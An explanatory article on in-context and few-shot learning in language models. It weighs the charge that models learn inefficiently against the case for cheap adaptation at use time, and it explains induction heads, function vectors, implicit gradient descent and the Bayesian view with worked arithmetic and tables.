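# Few-shot and in-context learning in pretrained models: does it answer the charge that AI learns inefficiently?

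## What is the dispute about?

Few-shot learning is learning a task from a handful of examples. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do a version of this. A user types a few examples of an unfamiliar task, and the model continues the task, often correctly. When the improvement comes only from the text in front of the model, with no further training, researchers call it in-context learning. Critics and defenders of these models disagree about how much this ability shows. Training such a model takes far more text than any person encounters in a lifetime, and critics take that as a sign that these systems lack something essential to general intelligence. Defenders answer that the trained model learns quickly, however much text its training required.

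### How a model could learn a new word

Brown and colleagues (2020) made up the word "whatpu" to test whether GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had just built, could use it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* defines a whatpu as a small furry animal from Tanzania.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Whatpu" is not a single token, so the model receives it in pieces, perhaps "what" and "pu". The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. This computation uses the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

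Before training, the model's weights are random and its predictions are worthless. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improves them. The developers run the model over an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. They trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens this way. If whatpus had appeared in thousands of the documents, pretraining would have already encoded the word in the model's weights.

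The word "whatpu" wasn't in the pretraining data, so the model has to learn it later. One option is fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of data or tasks. Developers would write a few hundred sentences about whatpus and adjust the model's weights until it predicted them well. Another option is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens the behavior that led to a reward. Developers could write questions with known answers (where do whatpus live, do they have fur), let the model try each one many times, and reward the attempts that an automatic check accepts. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and each complete attempt is called a rollout.

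Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change the weights, so they count as in-weight learning. What the model learns this way stays there for every later user, unless more training overwrites it.

In-context learning needs none of this. The user puts the definition of "whatpu" into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and asks for a sentence. The weights are the same afterwards as before. The model can use the word as long as the definition stands in the prompt, and a fresh conversation starts without a trace of it. (Brown and colleagues reserve "few-shot" for examples in a prompt. In the wider sense the term also covers fine-tuning on a handful of examples.)

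Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A model looks very efficient at learning the made-up word "whatpu" if we count only the one sentence in the prompt, but very inefficient if we also count the 300 billion tokens used to train it from random weights.

### How large is the gap?

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gives a recent version of the critique in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He treats sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence, so he considers poor sample efficiency a serious failing. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which at 16 waking hours a day comes to roughly 200 million words by the age of 18. He counts each word as one token, which is close enough for this comparison. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, train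 on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, but his figures support that only at the top of the range. At 10 trillion tokens, the difference would be 50,000-fold.

Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, gave an earlier estimate in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). He set bounds on how much language people receive. Children in talkative surroundings hear up to about a million words a month, and children who hear little language get perhaps a tenth of that. Reading adds more, so a literate 20-year-old may have reached 400 million words. He compared these figures with the training data of GPT-3, which he put at 500 billion tokens (the 300 billion above is what the model actually processed), and of Chinchilla, a 2022 model trained on about a trillion. He concluded that the models receive as much as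 about 100,000 times more language than children, and at least about 1,000 times more than the most literate adults.

The ratios below follow from the two authors' figures by simple division.

| Who against what | Human input | Model input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank: five-year-old who hears little language, against Chinchilla | 6 million words | 1 trillion tokens | about 170,000 |
| Frank: 20-year-old who reads a lot, against GPT-3 | 400 million words | 500 billion tokens | about 1,250 |
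| Patel: adult, against a frontier model at the low end | 200 million tokens | 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| Patel: adult, against a frontier model higher up | 200 million tokens | 100 trillion tokens | 500,000 |

Frank's "five orders of magnitude" and Patel's "close to a million" describe different people. Frank's figure is for a small child at the bottom of the range, and Patel's is for an ordinary adult. For the same person, the two ratios differ by more than the factor of ten these phrases suggest. Frank's upper bound for a 20-year-old who doesn't read is 200 million words, the same figure Patel uses, which gives a ratio of 5,000 for Chinchilla. Patel's ratio is ten to a hundred times larger, or more at the top of his range. All of the difference comes from the models, because developers in 2026 use far more text than they did in 2022.

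The growing gap is weak evidence that models have become worse learners, because sample efficiency compares learners at the same level of performance, and a frontier model of 2026 can do much that Chinchilla could not. Developers also use as much text as they can profitably get, which may be more than a model needs for any one ability. Frank also worries that it is difficult to tell when models and children have reached the same level, because researchers test models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with plenty of help.

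The word counts also leave out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that this input would total tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would shrink the gap to a factor in the hundreds or thousands. He doesn't think counting it answers the charge of inefficiency, since people who are blind or deaf miss much of this input and are no less intelligent.

All sides agree that some large gap exists. The machine-learning researcher Albert Gu writes in *More learning, less data* that the field has known about it for a while and ignored it because scaling worked so well. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, also acknowledged it in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He called it a genuine puzzle and guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

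### Where the few-shot reply came from

Amodei's main reason for not worrying about this inefficiency is that trained models adapt very well to what is in their context. The evidence for that goes back to the 2020 GPT-3 paper. At the time, the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task was to fine-tune it on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues noted that people usually need only a few examples or a simple instruction, and they tested GPT-3 the same way.

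They tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks under three main conditions. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction in ordinary English. The one-shot prompt added one worked example. The few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit within GPT-3's limit of about 2,000 tokens, typically between 10 and 100. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so any improvement from zero-shot to few-shot had to come from the prompt.

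Examples improved GPT-3's scores, though the size of the improvement varied a lot with the task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64 percent right with no examples, 68 percent with one and 71 percent with many. On a puzzle that asks the model to recover a word after stray punctuation and spaces have been inserted between its letters, the scores were about 8, 45 and 67 percent. This makes sense because examples can show the model how an unfamiliar puzzle works, but they can't supply the facts needed to answer a different trivia question. Scores hardly changed on some tasks, including several that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the model, and examples tended to help the larger models more. This is why people came to expect few-shot learning to improve with scale.

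In a more informal test, the researchers gave GPT-3 a definition of "whatpu" and a sentence using it, then only the definition of another invented word. For "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, the model wrote about getting one as a gift from an uncle and loving to play it at home. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote the past tense as "screeghed", which has a stray "h" but is otherwise what an English speaker might write. So the model picked up the exercise from one example and each new word from one definition.

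The result is charming but small, since it covers only a few words and the researchers judged the sentences by eye. The task is also easier than it looks. Once the prompt identifies a Gigamuru as a musical instrument, the rest of the sentence (one owns it, one plays it, an uncle might give it away) requires only general knowledge about instruments, which GPT-3 had from pretraining. A child who hears the word for the first time relies on prior knowledge in much the same way.

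Brown and colleagues supplied the defenders' best evidence, but they also attached two caveats that the argument has kept returning to. One is about data, and it is also the critics' complaint. They wrote that GPT-3 moves closer to human sample efficiency at the moment of use, but that it is still pretrained on much more text than a person reads in a lifetime. They listed poor sample efficiency in pretraining among the model's limitations and left it to future work.

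The other caveat is that the researchers could not tell whether GPT-3 learns a task afresh from the prompt or recognises one it learned in pretraining. The second possibility is now often called task location. The researchers expected the answer to differ between tasks. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, because a few sentence pairs could not teach a language, but they thought tasks involving nonsense words or scrambled letters were more likely to be learned from the prompt. They added that it is also unclear what people learn from scratch.

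The ability has grown considerably since. Amodei speaks of contexts of a million tokens, about 500 times what GPT-3 could take and enough for a whole manual rather than a few pages. But the original result still poses a puzzle, which *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern, describes: neural networks need far more data than people in pretraining, yet they seem roughly as good as people at learning from little data in narrow like-for-like comparisons, including in-context learning. If both observations are right, citing one does not refute the other.

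### Which cost counts?

The two sides often talk past each other because they mix up three quantities. Total data is everything a learner has taken in, including during pretraining. Marginal adaptation cost is the extra data or experience that a trained learner needs for one more task. Amortized pretraining cost is the pretraining data divided by the number of tasks or uses that benefit from it. When GPT-3 learns a made-up word from a prompt, its total is 300 billion tokens and its marginal cost is a few dozen tokens. If people send the model a billion prompts before it is retired, the amortized cost is 300 tokens per prompt. An adult who learns the same word has a total of perhaps 200 million tokens and a marginal cost of one sentence, but that total can't be divided among a billion other people, because they can't use the adult's brain.

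Optimists about current methods judge learning efficiency by marginal cost, because developers pay for pretraining once and spread that expense over billions of sessions. Patel sets out their case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). Critics reply that the inefficiency has only moved into pretraining, since children also learn new words and games from a few examples and, as Frank points out, reach that stage with a tiny fraction of the text that models need. Others, including Patel, accept that few-shot learning is real but think it is too narrow or too short-lived to answer the charge. They argue that developers still buy large amounts of expert data for each new skill, and that a model loses what it learns in a session unless that learning is added to its weights.

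## How can a model learn from its prompt when its weights do not change?

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, but the numbers it computes with them depend on the prompt, and learning from a prompt happens in those numbers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the weights and the earlier tokens to compute what it adds to the vector, so the word "whatpu" ends up with a different vector after a definition than it would have without one.

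### How earlier tokens affect later ones

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. A layer contains many attention heads, each with its own weights. A head multiplies every token's vector by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query is a search term, the key is a label for the token, and the value is the content the search returns.

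To process the current token, the head compares that token's query, q, with the key kᵢ of every token so far. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives q·kᵢ. A large sum means a good match. The head converts these sums into shares aᵢ that add up to one, and then averages the values vᵢ using those shares:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

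Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the sums from growing too large. The conversion into shares is called the softmax. A head "attends to" the tokens that get the largest shares.

The matrices stay fixed, but the queries, keys and values are computed from the prompt, so the same head can connect different tokens in different prompts. The model also stores the keys and values of every earlier token, so a definition at the top of the prompt is still available thousands of tokens later.

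### Induction heads

The best-understood way of learning from a prompt is a circuit that completes repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied it in 34 transformers at Anthropic. Suppose the prompt is "A whatpu is a small furry animal. We saw a what", with "whatpu" again split into "what" and "pu". The circuit supplies the missing "pu" in two steps:

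1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for the first "pu" now records that "what" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head processes the second "what". Its query matches the keys of tokens that came after an earlier "what". The first "pu" has such a key, so the head attends to it and raises the probability that "pu" comes next.

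The circuit completes A B … A with B, whatever A and B are. It works even on random tokens, and the researchers use this to identify induction heads. The circuit needs two layers because a head compares only the vectors of two tokens, and without the earlier step the vector for "pu" would not record what came before it.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts text once it has read more of it. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a lower loss is better. They subtracted the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model gives the correct token about 1.5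 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period.

After the jump, the models were much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where it occurs several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

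Even 2.5 billion tokens is about 12 times the 200 million words that Patel estimates a person takes in by age 18, so these models needed far more text than a person gets before they could learn from a prompt in this basic way. But those tokens were only 1 to 2 percent of the larger models' training, so acquiring this skill accounts for little of the total text they used.

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, giving a single layer information that would otherwise have to come from a previous-token head. One-layer models normally show little in-context learning, but with this change they showed much more, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. The researchers also removed induction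 heads from small trained models. In the simplest ones, which have only attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs it, not that the ability developed because the head formed. The architecture change is better evidence for that, but mostly in small models. Olsson and colleagues had no removal tests for their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

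Some induction heads match similar text as well as identical text, so they may explain more of few-shot learning than simple copying seems able to. In a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), the researchers found a head that could sort phrases by type. They wrote lines from four templates, each followed by its template's number. When the model reached the end of "January bird", this head attended mainly to "April fish", which follows the same template, and less to "grey bird", which shares a word. On problems like this, about 65 percent of its attention went to the right places.

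### Function vectors

The correct answer to a few-shot prompt often appears nowhere in the prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow", which it could not have copied. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested whether the model condenses the examples into a single vector that represents the task.

They gave a model the examples followed by a stand-in question, "Plum →", and recorded the last arrow's vector at an intermediate layer. Then they gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the recorded one. The stand-in question ensured that the recorded vector held no information about corn. They did this for 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, in models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The models kept 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy they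 had with the examples. With neither examples nor vector, they reached only 10 to 20 percent.

The vector even overrode examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from capitalizing letters, the model capitalized the letter 77 percent of the time. When the examples showed past tenses but the vector came from "-ing" forms, the model wrote the "-ing" form 95 percent of the time.

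In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) independently found something similar and traced it to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and ran the model on these prompts, replacing one head's output at a time with its recorded average. A few heads did much more than the rest to restore the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they added together the average outputs of the best 10 of 448 heads and called the sum a function vector.

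They then added this vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
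| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed phrases like 'The word "x" means' with the opposite of x in 1.5 percent of cases without the vector for opposites and in 55 percent with it.

Shuffled examples still show what the questions and answers look like, which may be why the vector does much better with them than with no examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts such a vector as properly formed only if it performs about as well as the examples themselves. Without examples, Llama 2 comes much closer to that standard than the two smaller models.

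A vector made from a few word pairs can't contain the whole French vocabulary, and Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a procedure the model already has. This explanation fits simple tasks like these well, but Hendel and colleagues warn that harder tasks may need more than one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the model builds the vector as a weighted sum of the examples, but describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

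### Which of these matters in larger models?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in models of every size. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled the top heads of each type by replacing their outputs with an average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

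Disabling function-vector heads did more damage than disabling induction heads. Disabling induction heads also seemed to do some damage, but heads that score highly for one role tend to score fairly highly for the other. The researchers therefore repeated the test, sparing any head in the top 2 percent for the other role. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads then did about as little harm as disabling heads at random, while disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably.

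Much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from measuring different things. Olsson and colleagues measured the improvement in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy on tasks with examples. When Yin and Steinhardt also used the loss measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank in larger ones. So the heads that improve a model's predictions over a long document can differ from those it uses to work out a task from ten examples. Model size also matters, since both types of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model.

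Yin and Steinhardt also used published training snapshots to follow the heads through training in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, less than 1 percent of the way through. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or 11 percent, and kept getting stronger until the end. Few-shot accuracy started rising when the induction heads appeared and kept rising afterward. The simplest form of in-context learning therefore needs little pretraining, but the mechanism that matters more for few-shot tasks develops over most of it.

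Many function-vector heads started as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps a model learn the more abstract skill later, but they also consider that these heads may do several jobs at once. A better test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function vectors still form.

The claim that the same division of labor holds in today's largest models is an extrapolation, because even GPT-3 was 25 times larger than the largest model in this comparison.

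### Gradient descent inside the prompt

To a statistician, learning means fitting a rule to data, and neither of these mechanisms looks much like that. Researchers have also studied whether a transformer can fit a rule to data while its weights stay fixed. In training, developers adjust the weights by gradient descent, a method that moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can produce the same result as one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt.

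Their prompts contain N pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, y = w·x, and end with an input x* that has no output. Every prompt uses a new random w, much as in earlier experiments by Garg and colleagues, so the model can't memorize the answer. A statistician would look for the w that makes this loss small:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent changes w by

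Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

where η is the size of the step. If w starts at zero, this is just (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the new input is

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x*)

An attention head without the softmax computes Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). If its weights make the query equal to x*, each key equal to xᵢ and each value equal to (η/N)yᵢ, the two formulas are the same. The head then makes the same prediction as a learner would after one step of training, without computing w explicitly.

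Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model must predict the output at 3. The head multiplies each example's input by 3, which gives 3 and 6. It multiplies these by the outputs 2 and 4, which gives 6 and 24, and adds them to get 30. It then multiplies the total by η divided by the number of examples, which is 0.4/2 = 0.2, and predicts 6, the correct output. One step gives the exact answer here because there is only one unknown number and the step size suits the data. With more unknowns, a single step usually only gets closer to the answer.

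The researchers then trained a single layer of this kind from scratch on random problems with ten-number inputs. Its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, and its weights matched their construction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single such layer can't do better than this on this kind of data. Von Oswald and colleagues found that models with more layers could do somewhat better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Most earlier work had found a single implicit step, but *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) requires the model to work out w itself.

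The algebra is exact, but the experiments cover small models trained only on synthetic regression problems. The basic construction also leaves out the softmax and assumes that each input arrives in the same token as its output, which isn't how text works, although the researchers found that early layers can learn to combine the two. They hypothesize that language models learn from context in similar ways, but they expect their results to explain only a limited part of the process. Hendel and colleagues cite some evidence of a link to gradient descent in language models on classification tasks, but note that it is not at all clear what set of rules a language model would be choosing from when it deals with ordinary language. The regression experiments are best taken as proof that fixed weights can carry out a learning algorithm. (Other researchers describe the same behavior as Bayesian inference,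 which leaves open how the model computes it.)

### Which training data produce the ability?

Developers don't build these mechanisms into a model. They emerge in training, depending on the data. Researchers have studied this with a small 12-layer transformer that reads a series of images and their labels and must then label one more image. The model can either store each class's label in its weights or find a similar image earlier in the series and use its label. The researchers tested the model's ability to use labels from the series with classes that were absent from training, and tested its stored knowledge with familiar classes whose labels did not appear in the series.

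The model learned to use the context when the data were bursty, meaning that a class could be rare overall but appear several times in any sequence of images that included it. Text is also bursty, since most documents never mention a particular village but a document about that village mentions it many times. In-context learning was also encouraged by more classes, more variation within each class and labels whose meaning changed, which makes sense because all of these make it harder to rely on memorized labels.

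But the conditions that favored learning from context tended to weaken learning in the weights. The model did well at both when the data were also skewed, with a few very common classes and many rare ones. The balance was best when a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second most common class appeared half as often as the most common one. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow this pattern. A model trained on such data can memorize the common classes and use the context for the rare ones. Architecture also matters. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, were worse at learning from context even when they were about as good at memorizing.

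If training continues long enough, small models trained on this kind of image data can lose in-context learning and rely on memorized labels instead. The language models described above don't show this decline. Olsson and colleagues' measure stayed flat after its early jump, and few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models rose until the end of training. A plausible reason is that a large body of text keeps supplying rare names and words that a model can't predict from memory. If so, the variety of the pretraining data matters as well as the amount.

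### How quickly do models learn from context?

An in-context learning curve plots a model's prediction loss against position in the text. The curve's starting height depends mostly on what the model has stored in its weights. The slope measures sample efficiency within the prompt, or how quickly the model learns from the text it is given.

In the November 2026 preprint *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues tried to get a steeper curve without a larger model, which would cost more every time someone used it. They cite earlier evidence that larger models have steeper curves. Olsson and colleagues found about the same drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens at every model size, but they add that the same drop is harder to achieve when the loss starts lower.

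Their model reads and writes normally for 256 tokens and then "sleeps". It runs those tokens through its layers again and uses the results to revise the keys and values it has stored for them. Later tokens attend to the revised versions. The weights don't change during sleep, so this is still in-context learning. N is the total number of passes over each token, so N = 1 is an ordinary model without sleep.

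They trained models of 48 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 100 billion tokens. The main result comes from a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on about 32 billion tokens, then trained a little further to handle longer texts. They tested it on code from 13 software projects that began in 2025, after the training data was collected. The ordinary model read about 16,000 tokens of a project before predicting the next 256. With two passes, the model reached the same loss after reading somewhat less than 8,000 tokens (2.10 times fewer), and with four passes, somewhat less than 7,000 (2.39 times fewer).

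The curves suggest that the sleeping models learn more from context than the ordinary model does. Their loss starts slightly higher, drops sharply after each sleep, and falls further below the ordinary model's as the text gets longer. They scored slightly lower on average on six standard tests whose questions are too short to trigger a sleep, so they had not simply stored more knowledge.

The sleeping models also did better on few-shot tasks. In one, the models had to sort sentences by sentiment, but the labels were "foo" and "bar", so they could learn what each label meant only from the examples. The ordinary model's gains shrank as examples were added, but the sleeping models kept improving. Four passes weren't always better than two.

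With sleep, the two-pass model takes about twice as much computation to train as the ordinary model, and the four-pass model about four times as much. A user with a long prompt also waits about two or four times as long for the first word of the answer, though generation after that is only about 3 or 8 percent slower. All the models trained on the same amount of text but used different amounts of computation, so the comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary model given equal computation would do as well. It does show that a model can become more sample-efficient in context without more pretraining data, at least at this small scale.

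## Why would a few examples be enough?

A few examples always fit more than one rule. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". But the two examples also fit other rules, such as "give the nationality of men and the occupation of women". A learner that finds the intended rule this quickly must have favored it before seeing any examples. In statistics, a learner's prior is the probability it gives each rule before seeing the examples, and its posterior is the probability it gives each rule afterward. Bayes' rule is the formula for calculating the posterior from the prior and the examples.

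*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a language model acquires a prior in pretraining and that learning from a prompt amounts to updating that prior by Bayes' rule.

### Predicting text from hidden tasks

Xie and colleagues assume that every pretraining document has a hidden "concept", written θ, which determines what kind of text it is. In a short biography, for example, a name leads to a nationality and then an occupation. The model never sees θ, but it has to work out θ from the first sentences to predict the later ones well. A few-shot prompt also has a concept that all its examples share, so the same skill applies. The model's prediction is then the posterior predictive distribution:

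p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt), summed over every concept θ

The left side is the probability of a particular continuation, such as "Polish", given the prompt. On the right, p(output | θ, prompt) is the probability of that continuation if θ is the right concept, and p(θ | prompt) is the posterior probability of θ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(prompt | θ) · p(θ), where p(prompt | θ) measures how well θ accounts for the prompt and p(θ) is the prior probability of θ.

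So the prediction is a weighted average over concepts. Suppose the Einstein and Gandhi examples leave 95 percent of the probability on "nationality" and 5 percent on "occupation". If "Polish" has a probability of 0.8 under "nationality" and zero under "occupation", the model should give it a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. With more examples, the weight on "occupation" falls toward zero, and the model behaves as if someone had told it the task.

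Pretraining pushes a model toward this formula because following it gives the lowest average loss. If 70 percent of the documents that begin in a certain way continue with "Polish", a model minimizes its average loss by giving "Polish" a probability of exactly 70 percent. The formula calculates that percentage. Among all documents with a given beginning, a share p(θ | prompt) come from concept θ, and a share p(output | θ, prompt) of those continue with the output in question. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) proves that the average loss equals a constant plus the average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model's predictions and the posterior predictive distribution. This distance is zero only when the two match, so any departure from the formula raises the loss, though a real model may lack the size or the training to eliminate every departure.

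Few-shot prompts make this harder because they don't look like ordinary documents. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the model could take the jump as evidence for some other concept. Xie and colleagues prove that if the information each example gives about the concept outweighs the noise from the jumps, the model still finds the right answer as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because the text of the questions is also evidence about the task.

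The proof requires strong assumptions. Each concept must produce text through a hidden Markov model, a simple random process in which an unseen state keeps changing and emits one token at a time. The trained model must match the pretraining distribution exactly, and the prompt's concept must be among those in pretraining. Real text is much more complex, so the theorem shows that in-context learning can arise this way but doesn't prove that it does in GPT-3.

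### How many examples does it take?

Bayes' rule also determines how many examples a learner needs. It is easiest to see in terms of odds. An example "favors the right rule 4 to 1" if it is four times as probable under the right rule as under the alternatives. This would happen if each example sorted an item into one of four categories, the right rule always gave the category shown, and every wrong rule spread its bets evenly over all four. If the examples are independent, the learner multiplies its odds by 4 for each one:

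odds after n examples = prior odds × 4ⁿ

To allow for other strengths of evidence, let A be the prior odds against the right rule, C the odds wanted in its favor, and D the average logarithm of the evidence ratio per example. The odds start at 1/A and must reach C. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the number of examples is

n = (log A + log C) / D

rounded up. Any base works if all three logarithms share it. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and an example that favors the right rule 4 to 1 carries 2 bits of evidence.

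Starting from even prior odds, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right rule, or about 95 percent confidence, takes log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits of evidence. At 2 bits per example, three examples are enough. If the prior odds are a million to one against the right rule, overcoming them takes another 19.9 bits. The total is then 24.3 bits, which takes 13 examples.

The table gives the number of examples needed for odds of 20 to 1, depending on the prior and on how strongly each example favors the right rule.

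| Prior odds against the right rule | 1.1 to 1 per example | 4 to 1 per example | 100 to 1 per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 32 | 3 | 1 |
| A thousand to one | 104 | 8 | 3 |
| A million to one | 177 | 13 | 4 |
| A billion to one | 249 | 18 | 6 |

These are typical numbers, since a run of uninformative examples would make the learner slower. A learner with even prior odds and weak examples needs more of them than a learner with billion-to-one odds against the right rule and good examples. D is small when the right rule and a rival nearly always give the same predictions, but then choosing the wrong one does little harm. Xie and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that when a prompt can't separate two concepts, the concepts give similar predictions, and the extra error shrinks as the examples get longer.

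### What this means for the critics

The critics are right that most of the speed comes from the prior. Suppose a learner has to sort 100 items into four categories and has no useful prior, so it considers every possible assignment equally likely. Each example gives it the category of one item and no information about the other 99, so it has to see all 100. A learner that already expects animals to go together and tools to go together might need only one example per category. Both learners use Bayes' rule perfectly and differ only in what they knew at the start. On this theory, GPT-3 acquired its prior knowledge by training on 300 billion tokens.

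But the arithmetic also undercuts a stronger version of the critique, that a model can pick up only what it already expects. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds against a rule, so making the rule a million times less likely adds only ten examples if each favors the rule 4 to 1. The number needed also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. A rule that is one of a million equally likely candidates starts at about a million to one against, and doubling the number of candidates adds half an example. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for a more general setting, an upper bound on error of log(N)/τ for N candidate components and a context of length τ. A model can therefore give a small prior probability to each of an enormous number of rules and still learn any of them quickly.

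The exception is a rule with a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise because zero times anything is zero. Xie and colleagues saw such failures when they trained small transformers on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. The models' accuracy improved with more examples when a prompt used one of the five concepts, but not when it used a new one. Learning from examples also failed when they pretrained a model on a single concept, presumably because the model never had to infer which concept had generated the text.

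A model that has seen only five concepts will probably give little weight to a sixth. It is harder to tell how much a large model rules out, because a rule can have a positive prior without ever appearing in the training data. In a Stanford AI Lab blog post explaining the theory, researchers suggest treating a concept as a combination of parts, such as a grammatical form and a subject matter. A model that has learned a thousand of each could then give some probability to a million combinations, most of which it has never seen. The researchers suggest this because GPT-3 did almost perfectly on an odd task that paired sports with animals, and vegetables with sports. They say that explaining such cases needs more work. The dispute over whether models can learn something new is partly about how far such recombination extends.

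### What "amortized inference" means

Applying the formula directly would be extremely slow, because a program would have to go through every possible concept, calculate how well each one explains the prompt, and average all their predictions. Statisticians can approximate this, but their usual methods start from scratch with each new dataset. A pretrained model instead makes its prediction by running the prompt's tokens through its layers. In training, it learned a shortcut that approximates the result of the long calculation, and it uses the same shortcut for every prompt. This is called amortized inference.

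Training a network across many tasks so that it learns new ones faster is called meta-learning. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes it as turning a hard problem of probabilistic inference into a regression problem. Developers train the network to predict the next item in sequences from many tasks, without having to write down a prior or program Bayes' rule. The network that predicts best behaves as if it were doing the inference. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) adds that the network doesn't need labels identifying which task a sequence comes from. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), earlier experiments confirmed that networks trained this way can make Bayes-optimal predictions, which are the best possible on average for those tasks.

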